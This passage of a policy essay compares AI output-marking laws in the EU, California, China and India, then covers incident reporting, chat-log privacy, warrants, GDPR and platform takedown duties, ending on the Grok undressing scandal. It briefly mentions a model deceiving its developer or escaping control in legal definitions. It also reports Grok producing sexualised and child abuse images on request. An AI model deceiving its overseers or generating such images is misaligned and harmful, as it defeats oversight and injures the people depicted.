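China and India also require marks, and their rules involve the user more directly. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the metadata that include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own duty to label it. The provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months, which makes that user easier to trace.

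Other Chinese rules, adopted in 2022 and 2023, go beyond marking. Providers must verify users' real identities. If they discover someone using a generative service for illegal activity, they must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. As issued, the amendments require services that create synthetic audio or visual content to label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. Services must also warn users that misuse can lead to suspension and, where the law allows, to the disclosure of their identity to a victim.

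The Chinese and Indian entries below follow the rules as adopted, and later amendments may have changed the details.

| Requirement | EU: Article 50(2) and the Code | California: SB 942 as amended | China: labelling and related rules | India: 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Hidden mark on images, audio, video and text, except very short text | Hidden mark on images, audio and video | Visible and hidden labels, including on text | Visible or audible label and metadata on audio and visual content |
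| Public detector | Yes, but providers may restrict text detectors to experts | Yes, free | No general duty on providers; platforms check metadata | No general duty on providers; large platforms check users' declarations |
| Provider's name in the mark | Optional | Required, directly or by link | Name or code required | Identifier for the service |
| User's identity | Not required | Not required | Not in the mark, but providers verify identity separately | Not in the mark; possible disclosure to victims |
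| Logs of outputs | Optional | Not required | Records for six months when a user receives content without a visible label | Not part of the marking duty |
| Report to an authority | No duty to report misuse; documents on request | Only when a licensee fails to deal with a broken marking system | Illegal content and illegal use | Offences that other laws already require services to report |

None of these laws requires the mark to name the user. They differ mainly in whether a separate rule requires the provider to collect the user's name or pass it on.

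### What marking costs, and who pays

TechNet, a technology trade association, supported California's SB 1000 on condition of further changes, and the committee recorded no opposition in June 2026. TechNet mainly feared that a developer could become liable for content that its business customers generated without the developer's knowledge, and that the bill would make developers police companies further down the supply chain.

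The final law addresses part of this complaint. A developer must tell its licensees about their obligations and act if it knows that one of them has broken the marking system, but it does not have to monitor them. The European guidelines also have an exception for outputs that stay inside closed business environments with suitable safeguards, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot use it. Faegre Drinker notes that cost alone does not excuse a provider, although it can affect what counts as proportionate.

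Small developers have a stronger objection. Now that California has dropped its user threshold, a student who puts an image generator online has, on paper, much the same duties as Google. Shared tools should lower the cost of compliance. The student can send users to another organisation's verification tool, and in Europe a small provider can rely on marks that the underlying model's developer has built in. The Code also lets small companies document compliance more simply. But this help is only useful if the underlying model has a suitable mark, and many models that anyone can download may lack one.

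### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and remove the code that adds a watermark, and no legislature can recall the copies already downloaded. The committee noted that people have exploited open-source models to make image-based sexual abuse cheaper and more accessible, including through apps that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images.

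Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to open-source systems, so a free image generator that is ready to use must mark its outputs. The duty does not cover a bare model that someone else has to build into a system, although the European Commission encourages its developer to add marks anyway. If a company turns that model into an app under its own name, the company becomes the provider and must mark the outputs. This makes legal sense, but it will not help much against an anonymous app operator who ignores European law.

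The Code requires even less of open-source signatories. They do not have to forbid people from removing metadata and can instead advise against it in their documentation, because a prohibition might conflict with an open-source licence. California has tried to restrict distribution instead. From January 2027, websites that host generative systems may not knowingly offer ones that lack the required hidden disclosures. This could make unmarked systems harder to find, but only on sites within California's jurisdiction.

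Supporters of marking can fairly reply that a law can be useful without catching everyone. The fake pictures of Maduro and McConnell came from mainstream tools, and in both cases a watermark let fact-checkers show that AI was involved. Many people who make fakes probably use whichever tool is most convenient.

A determined operation will look for an unmarked tool or try to remove the marks, as Storm-2139's software could already do with metadata. Such operations will benefit if people come to trust content because it has no mark, so detectors need to carry a clear warning that a missing mark doesn't prove content was made without AI. Open models limit what marking laws can achieve, but that is a weak reason to let the largest providers leave their outputs unmarked.

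### Incident-reporting laws mostly wait for a catastrophe

A separate group of laws requires developers to report safety incidents to the authorities, but most of the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their reports falls outside these laws.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). The law as signed in September 2025 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

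A user who built a biological weapon with a model's help could meet that definition, but only after the harm had occurred. Anthropic would apparently not have had to report the chikungunya platform under this part of the law, because it found the platform before anyone was known to have been harmed. An ordinary romance scam or influence operation would also fall outside the definition. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

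New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version was due to apply from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline is useful after a terrible incident, but the duty still does not cover everyday misuse.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are harder to interpret. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" could cover some misuse, such as a killing that a user planned with a model's help. But the Act describes a serious incident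 as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that writes propaganda on request has arguably worked as designed. The 2025 code of practice for these models adds reporting procedures and deadlines, but no general duty to report misuse.

### A duty to make content recognisable is not a duty to act

Suppose someone posted the fake McConnell picture today and a reporter in Brussels or Sacramento wanted to check it. The law would require OpenAI to mark the picture and give the reporter a detector. Once the detector found the mark, neither Article 50(2) nor California's transparency law would require OpenAI to look for the account, warn the senator, contact X or tell a regulator. A takedown law might require the platform to act, but that would be a separate duty with its own conditions.

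OpenAI might not learn of the match, because it already chooses not to keep what people upload to its checker. The Code commits every signatory to the same practice, with limited exceptions such as protecting the detector from abuse, and California has similar restrictions on personal information. These rules protect a journalist who checks a confidential document or a victim who checks an intimate image, but someone still has to report the misuse separately.

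California has shown that a legislature can write a limited duty to act. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the provider's system so that it no longer complies with the marking law, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system, and must report what it did. If it sends no report, or admits that it has done neither, the provider must tell the attorney general, as Morrison Foerster explains. This process would not apply to a licensee that left the marks intact but used the system to make scam advertisements.

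A similar duty for misuse would need an equally clear trigger. A detected watermark would be a poor one, because it does not show whether a picture is a fraud or a joke. A confirmed theft of a customer's key would be much better, since the developer already has the relevant facts and knows whom to tell. The law could also require a developer to respond within a fixed time when a victim or platform sends it a specific, credible complaint. The developer could comply without searching everyone's conversations, and it could still decide that the complaint was wrong.

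China's 2023 rules show the danger of a broad duty to report. Providers there must act on and report illegal use, which can include fraud but also political speech that the state forbids, so a report can expose a dissident. A democratic legislature could limit reporting to a few serious offences that the provider had already confirmed. The provider would still need to keep enough information about its users to confirm an offence, and the European Code expressly avoids any general commitment to retain prompts or monitor conversations.

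## The case for limiting what developers monitor and pass on

The records that let a developer confirm an offence also let other people find out what its innocent customers typed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital rights group, gives "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest" as examples of prompts that people would want to keep private. Most people who ask these questions have done nothing wrong, but a hostile prosecutor or a violent partner could use the questions to hurt them.

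EFF argues that without privacy people would hold back from using chatbots to learn or seek help. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, agrees that uncertainty makes users censor themselves, and adds that others reveal too much because they wrongly assume their chats are confidential. It is hard to know how large either effect is. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so privacy worries had not kept people away in large numbers, although they may have changed what people asked.

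Tracing outputs can also expose people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo about corruption, then sends it to a newspaper. If the developer can link any text to the account that produced it, anyone who has the memo and can make the developer search its records can identify the civil servant. The same search would expose a dissident who used the chatbot to write an anonymous leaflet, or a patient who used it to describe an illness on a forum. Tracing works equally well on harmless content, so people's safety depends on who may use it and under what rules.

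These groups generally accept that the police may read someone's chats in a particular case, but want them to get a warrant first. EFF also asks AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) backs a bill in the US Congress that would bar companies from giving the police chat logs without a warrant and let users delete their logs. Such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, or a developer that learned of a planned killing might have to wait for the police to come to it.

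Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another American civil-liberties group, noted that AI agents connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login details (cited in Abdalla, 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). He also said that what a government can obtain from an AI company depends on whether the company kept the data and can link it to a user. Much of the privacy argument is therefore about what developers store.

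### What each method has to store

A watermark requires the least storage, because the developer only has to keep a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that neither the watermark nor the key can be used to recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. Signed metadata is stored in the file itself, so the developer does not need its own copy. The other methods all require a database.

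| Method | What the developer keeps | What someone with access could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark without user identity | A secret key | Whether the model probably helped to make a given text, image or recording |
| Signed metadata | Signing keys | Which tool made or changed a file, and often when |
| Fingerprint store | A compact descriptor of each output | Whether the model made something they already have |
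| Output log | Each output in full | Everything the model wrote |
| Log tied to prompts and accounts | Outputs, prompts and account details | Who asked for what, and when |

An output log can be sensitive even if it contains no names, since a chatbot's answer to a medical question often repeats the symptoms. A store of fingerprints is safer if stolen, because the thief usually could not reconstruct the conversations from it. But if the developer adds an account number to each fingerprint, the store will expose the civil servant just as surely as a full log would, because the person searching already has the memo. The methods that protect users best are generally the least useful for enforcement. A watermark, for example, can also be designed to carry an account identifier, which would make it more useful for enforcement and more dangerous for users.

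### Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the European Code

Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the European Code of Practice covers optional fingerprinting and logging. It suggests that logging may suit text and fingerprinting may be better for audio and images.

A signatory that uses either method must limit it to output data, so a log kept under this provision cannot include prompts. The signatory must also comply with EU data protection law and respect the protection of journalists' sources. Users must be able to read the logging policy and control what the signatory logs, who can access the logs and how long they are kept. The signatory must delete a log as soon as it has served its purpose.

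These limits would help a newspaper that uses a model to edit a confidential document, but also a propagandist, who could presumably choose to have as little logged as possible. A log that users control can help show where ordinary content came from, but it is a poor way to catch people who expect someone to look for them.

The Sub-measure ends by stating that it creates no general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts or user interactions. It does not ban these practices, so a developer that keeps prompts to detect misuse can apparently continue to do so under its own terms, provided it complies with data protection law. The Code's marking duty therefore does not require a company to record everyone's conversations, but the Code leaves the wider question of monitoring open.

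The European Commission's text also encourages companies, where technically feasible, to let people submit a derivative of a file to a detector instead of the file itself. The derivative would not reveal the file's meaning, so someone could check a private document without showing it to the developer.

### How long developers keep conversations

Thirty days is a common limit on retaining business customers' data, including on OpenAI's API in 2025 and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts.

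Developers usually keep consumer chats longer, partly because people want to return to them. Anthropic's consumer terms from autumn 2025 allowed it to keep chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them. If the user did not, it removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If its systems flagged a conversation as breaking the rules, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google's terms at that time allowed it to keep Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after the user deleted them.

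Keeping flagged chats longer makes sense if the flag is right, because an investigator may need months to connect several accounts. But when a flag is wrong, the developer keeps a novelist's murder scene or an abuse victim's questions longer than other users' conversations. Human review also exposes these chats to more people. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

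Safety work is only partly to blame for the records that developers keep. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study that found leading companies use conversations to train their models. In the second part of his study, Christakis notes that features such as memory and personalisation, which make a chatbot more useful, also make its records easier to search and to demand. A developer could stop monitoring for misuse and still hold years of its customers' conversations.

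### The New York Times case and the limits of deletion

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that might contain evidence. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats as well as the API outputs that OpenAI had been deleting after 30 days.

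Two users tried to intervene and failed. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* (Belanger, 2025) reported that the judge rejected the first request, which a man had made on behalf of his company, because the company should have hired a lawyer to draft it. The court lifted the blanket order that autumn, but for several months OpenAI could not fully honour users' deletion requests. It had received about 752,000 of these in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (OpenAI, 2026).

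In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain how handing them over put users' privacy at risk, given that a protective order was in place. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users. Christakis reports that the demand later grew to more than 100 million conversations.

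The privacy objection is serious, even though OpenAI was defending itself against a costly lawsuit and had its own reasons to resist. Removing account details does not remove a name, an employer or an unusual illness that a user mentioned in the conversation. Almost none of these users had anything to do with the dispute, and most could not have known that their chats might become evidence in it.

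Chats also reach court in smaller cases. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) identifies 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager sued social media companies, saying they had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations on the public record, including one in which he tried to understand a remark by his father. In criminal cases, police often get chats from a suspect's own phone, usually because the suspect agrees to a search. Stricter retention rules for developers would do little to prevent that.

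### Warrants that start from an output

The first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data was meant to identify a suspect from his ChatGPT conversations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation investigation in which agents knew the suspect only by an online username. He told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and shared the reply. In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant that specified the account by his prompts and ChatGPT's responses, and ordered OpenAI to reveal whose it was.

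OpenAI apparently complied with the warrant by providing a spreadsheet of data, and the government arrested a suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar of surveillance law, regards this warrant as properly limited because it sought one person, whom other evidence already linked to the crime, and because long, specific replies made a false match very unlikely. She worries about later warrants, because if OpenAI can find the one account that received a particular reply, it can probably also list every account that asked a particular question, such as how to stay safe at a protest.

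Google's experience suggests this worry is reasonable. Police began sending it geofence warrants, which demand information about every phone near a given place at a given time. Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

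#### How many requests developers receive

AI companies still receive few government requests for user data, but the number is rising quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, of which 146 were for the content of conversations. Most of the rest were for information such as names and email addresses.

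Developers do not always disclose data when asked. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, but in only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts while the authorities sought legal permission to see it.

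The copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, while half a year of government requests for content led it to disclose data from only 84 accounts. But the government requests targeted identifiable people, who could go to prison as a result. The counts also exclude users whom OpenAI reports to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many there are.

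#### Whether the police need a warrant

Pfefferkorn argues that both prompts and responses are the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the US law on access to stored electronic messages. OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to obtain.

The constitutional position is less certain. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" they can lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories.

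In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police conducted a search when they obtained a man's phone location data from Google, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). The decision does not mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think it weakens the argument that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. That seems right, since a conversation can reveal at least as much about someone as a few hours of their movements, but it is only a prediction about how courts will rule.

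### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment normally restrains only the government, so a developer that chooses to scan its customers' chats and finds evidence of a crime can usually pass it to the police without violating the Constitution. But if the developer is really acting for the government, it becomes a state agent, and its search needs the same justification as a police search. *Online service providers and child exploitation* notes that it is often unclear when this happens.

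Most court rulings on whether a company acts for the government when it scans users' files come from cases about child sexual abuse images. A Wisconsin man argued that Google had done so when it scanned his files, because federal laws on reporting such images had drawn the government into the search. The court disagreed, reasoning in an opinion excerpted on FourthAmendment.com that the government became involved only after Google had scanned and viewed the files, and that Google had a business reason to keep such material off its service.

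A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about the messaging service Kik in 2025. But it also held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives these reports, is a governmental entity for Fourth Amendment purposes, as Mondaq's *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs* explains. The more closely a company works with such a body before it searches, the easier it is to argue that they are acting together.

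A law requiring developers to detect and report misuse would go further than US law on child abuse images, which obliges providers to report images they know about but not to look for them. Park (2025), writing in the *Columbia Law Review*, examined a bill that would have extended mandatory reporting to drug crimes and prohibited deliberate blindness to them. Park concluded that the bill would push providers into large-scale automated searches and raise new constitutional questions. Identifying drug crimes, fraud or propaganda also depends much more on context than identifying abuse images does.

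A broad duty to monitor and report misuse could backfire. If a court decided that the law had turned a developer into a state agent, it might exclude the evidence and let a guilty person go free. The law is contested even for existing reporting duties. The privacy group PPSA (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to consider whether officials conduct a search when they look at files that a company had to report but had not viewed. A narrow duty to report what a developer has already confirmed avoids most of this problem, because it gives the developer no new reason to search.

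### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a developer to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to collect no more than its purpose requires and to delete the data once that purpose has ended. Detecting abuse can count as a legitimate interest, but the developer must show that the processing is necessary and weigh it against users' rights. Chat logs often contain data about health, political opinions or sexuality, which gets extra protection.

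The GDPR does not prohibit developers from reporting possible crimes to the police, and its preamble recognises that a company may have a legitimate interest in doing so in an individual case. Routinely reporting every user flagged by a filter would be much harder to justify. Users can also ask to see their data or have it deleted, although the company may refuse to delete what it needs for a legal claim.

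A European law requiring developers to log every conversation would also face a legal obstacle. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. Those records left out what people had said, which conversation logs would include.

### Notice and appeal

Users can contest a developer's action against them only if they know about it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. That is fewer than four appeals per hundred bans, and about 3% of the appeals succeeded.

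These figures could mean that Anthropic rarely makes mistakes, that many innocent users give up, or that reviewers seldom change their minds. The appeal rate may also look low because many of the banned accounts belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead. No one can tell these explanations apart unless Anthropic publishes the reasons for its bans or has someone outside the company recheck a random sample.

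A useful notice would tell the user which rule they had broken and how to appeal. It would not have to reveal how the developer caught them, which investigators want to keep secret. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or for breaking their terms. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers certain features of its Claude app, and OpenAI also reports under it. Business customers who use a model through an API may have to rely on their contracts instead.

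A mistaken ban does more damage when developers share information, since someone could lose access to several services because of one company's error. A company that corrects a mistake should therefore tell everyone who received the original warning.

Users also need notice when a government asks for their data. Anthropic says it notifies them unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosure in civil cases "where legally possible and appropriate". EFF makes a stricter demand for advance notice, which would give users time to challenge a request themselves.

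### Repeat abuse and privacy-preserving analysis

Developers have a strong reply to these arguments, which is that a company cannot recognise customers it has already banned if it keeps no record of them. Anthropic, for example, could connect the 29 accounts behind the fake-news operation in Bangladesh only because it had kept some record of the earlier ones. Zero retention has a similar drawback, although in the chikungunya case it made the investigation harder but not impossible.

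Payment details, sign-up information and patterns of activity may be enough to recognise a banned user without using their conversations. A developer could delete most chats quickly and keep a limited file on accounts it has confirmed as abusive, with a fixed expiry date and a way to appeal. This would deal with many banned users who return, while exposing far fewer innocent users.

It would help less with tracing published content. Matching the Rybar comments and answering the Sherlock Holmes warrant both depended on a searchable record of what the model had written. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI could redesign its systems so that it could not answer such warrants, as Google did with location data. OpenAI probably could, but it would then also struggle to trace a batch of propaganda back to an account.

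One possible compromise is to analyse conversations without showing them to staff. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations and leaves out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries so that analysts see patterns across many users. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although the individual conversations had looked acceptable. The system exposes much less to employees than reading chats would, but a machine still has to read everyone's conversations. Anthropic also has to link a suspicious group back to accounts before it can ban anyone, so a court could presumably order it to make the same link.

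Meta has gone further with a WhatsApp mode launched in May 2026. Christakis explains that Meta AI processes these chats inside hardware that Meta designed to keep itself from seeing them. The company cannot easily hand over or leak a conversation it cannot read, but it also cannot notice that someone is planning an attack. Participants in the discussion Abdalla describes cautioned that the protection depends on how a company implements such technology.

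A sealed system could in principle still watermark its model's output. A newspaper could then recognise a fake and a platform could remove it, even though the developer could not find the account that made it.

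## The case for placing the main duty on platforms

A platform can remove a fake without seeing the prompt or a log of anyone's conversations, so a duty on platforms avoids much of the privacy problem. The US Federal Trade Commission tells victims of intimate-image abuse that only platforms can remove the pictures. A developer can ban the account responsible, but the ban doesn't remove copies already posted.

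### Distribution as the hard part

Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in 2024, just after the company banned accounts linked to five influence operations. In a story on the website of KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, he said that AI helped such operations write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) rated the five on a six-point scale of how far an operation has spread. None scored above 2, which means that they posted on several platforms without spreading into real communities.

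Nimmo still holds this view. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, an EU project against disinformation, he said of a convincing AI-written article that "without a distribution network, it reaches no one". He was speaking after October 2025, when OpenAI had been publishing threat reports for nearly two years. His employer benefits from the argument, since it shifts attention from the model to the platform, but the difference in view counts between the Rybar tweets supports him. He also warned in 2024 that an operation can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is watching.

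NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* complicates this case by reporting that AI now automates the whole process, including the fake personas and the adjustments that operators used to make by hand. If so, distribution is also starting to take less work. But automated personas still need accounts on X or Telegram, so this would make the platforms' job harder without shifting it to anyone else.

The argument is weaker for harms that don't need an audience. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, notes that since February 2026 it has been unlawful in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. Private fraud is also hard for a platform to spot. In the Cambodian romance scam, other Telegram users couldn't see the conversations to report them, so OpenAI could probably see more of the scam than Telegram could.

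### Models with no account to ban

When someone runs a downloaded image model on their own computer, the model's developer cannot read their prompts, search a log or ban them. If the resulting picture reaches Instagram, Instagram may be the first company able to act. Strict duties on companies that host their own models could also push the worst users towards models that nobody monitors.

It is unclear how many people would move to running a model privately, since this takes some skill. People without that skill may use a website or app built on an open model, and a regulator or victim can at least pursue the operator. A class action described by Michigan Public (2026) names SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Stability AI, which is best known for image models that anyone can download. The plaintiffs allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of children. Courts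 may therefore have to consider what a developer owes when it has given up control of its model.

Legislators can target the tools instead, but narrow laws of this kind are hard to write. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, which removes clothes from photographs, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for such apps but argues that the ban is far too broad and fairly clearly unconstitutional. A rule requiring platforms to remove images is easier to keep narrow because it applies to a particular picture.

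Platforms therefore need to be able to act without a developer's help, but a developer that has logs and a confirmed case of misuse can still share what it knows.

### How takedown cooperation works

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case that would suit cooperation. Users had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity costs and edit images to support the same story. Likely inauthentic X accounts then posted the material with hashtags such as #capacityauction.

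A developer that wants a platform to act on such a case can start by sending the account names and links to the posts. These are the quickest to check, but they cover only what the developer has already found. It can add the generated text so the platform can search for more copies, although light rewording may defeat an exact search. For images, it can send hashes, which let the platform look for a file without receiving the picture. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops or compresses the image. Platforms can also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture does, although they produce some false matches. The developer does not have to send the customer's name or the rest of the conversation.

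The platform then has to check the lead against its own records, which show whether the accounts share devices, phone numbers or login patterns. The developer usually can't see this. The platform also has to consider innocent explanations, since a real person may have copied a comment they agreed with or asked ChatGPT to polish an opinion they sincerely held. It must then decide whether the post breaks its rules or the law, and what to do about it.

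The decision to remove a post belongs to the platform, subject to any appeal or court order. Even Ofcom judges only whether platforms' systems are adequate. It does not tell them which posts to remove, and leaves them to decide whether particular content is illegal. A developer has even less authority over someone else's service, and although it may know how a post was written, that does not make the post unlawful.

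Platforms can share findings that help developers disrupt more misuse. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that OpenAI disrupted a scam network in late 2024. Meta then investigated the related Facebook accounts, identified scam centres in Cambodia and shared its findings with OpenAI, which could then disrupt more of the activity. Both companies also acted against Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. OpenAI stopped the firm's activity on ChatGPT, while Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

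Intimate images have more established reporting channels. The FTC suggests that platforms share hashes of these images with StopNCII.org for adults and with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's Take It Down service for minors, so that other platforms can block the same files. A developer could in principle contribute hashes too, but for images of adults it would usually need to hear from the victim first, because it cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented.

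### Notices and trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a formal procedure for removal requests. Hosting services, which store content for their users and include social media platforms, must let anyone electronically report content they believe is illegal. An AI developer can use this procedure, but the article does not require it to.

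The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The sender must confirm that they believe the notice is accurate and, unless they are reporting child sexual abuse, supply a name and email address. The service must acknowledge the notice, decide on it in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the sender the result. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the decision. But a notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis gives the service knowledge of the content, and the service can then lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act quickly.

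The service must normally give reasons to the person whose post it removes, as it must when it suspends an account. On all but the smallest platforms, that person can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body. The person who reported the post can do the same if the platform refuses to act.

All but the smallest platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and deal with them without undue delay, though the platforms still make the decision themselves. A national regulator awards trusted flagger status to organisations that have expertise in finding illegal content, work accurately and are independent of online platforms. It can withdraw the status from a flagger that sends too many poor notices. A developer could perhaps apply, but Google, which owns YouTube, would struggle to pass the independence test, as would xAI.

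The procedure works better for forged intimate images than for influence operations because it covers only illegal content. A misleading comment about electricity prices is generally lawful, even if the person behind it is pretending to be someone else, so a developer that reports one has to rely on the platform's own rules against fake accounts.

Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce risks that their services create for society. The AI Act adds little here because, under the draft guidelines, a platform that only hosts other people's AI content is generally not a deployer (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

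### The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States has a stricter deadline for a much narrower kind of content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, and the FTC (2026) began enforcing its removal rules a year later. When a platform receives a valid request about an intimate image shared without consent, it must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The rule covers both real photographs and AI-made forgeries, so the victim does not have to prove which model made the picture. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

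According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the request must include the signature of the person in the image or of someone they have authorised, along with contact details, a statement of good faith and enough information to find the image. A developer that recognises its own output therefore cannot start the 48-hour deadline by itself. It could tell the platform informally or, if a victim has already complained, help them find the posts.

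The Act covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and those that regularly publish, host or make available intimate images without consent. A general chatbot that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it does not obviously fit either description. But the FTC has read the second description fairly broadly. In letters to nudification services on 20 May 2026, it said it had reason to believe that they were covered and had failed to offer victims a removal process.

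Under a short deadline, platforms may also remove too much. JD Supra's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform* notes that the Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. A cautious platform therefore risks more by leaving a picture up than by taking it down. That seems a reasonable trade for intimate images, where a few days online can do lasting damage. It would be much riskier for political posts, such as the fake picture of McConnell on life support, but the Act does not cover those.

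### Grok, where one group owned the model and the platform

The January 2026 scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok is an unusually good test of this position because xAI owned X, so neither the developer nor the platform had to persuade an outside company to share evidence or act on it.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Computer Weekly reports that a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the last week of December, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

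The source of an image was often obvious, because Grok had its own account on X, where people could request pictures in public and receive them in reply. Anyone reading the exchange could see which model had made the image and which account had asked for it, without a watermark or a search of the logs, though the person behind the account might be using a false name.

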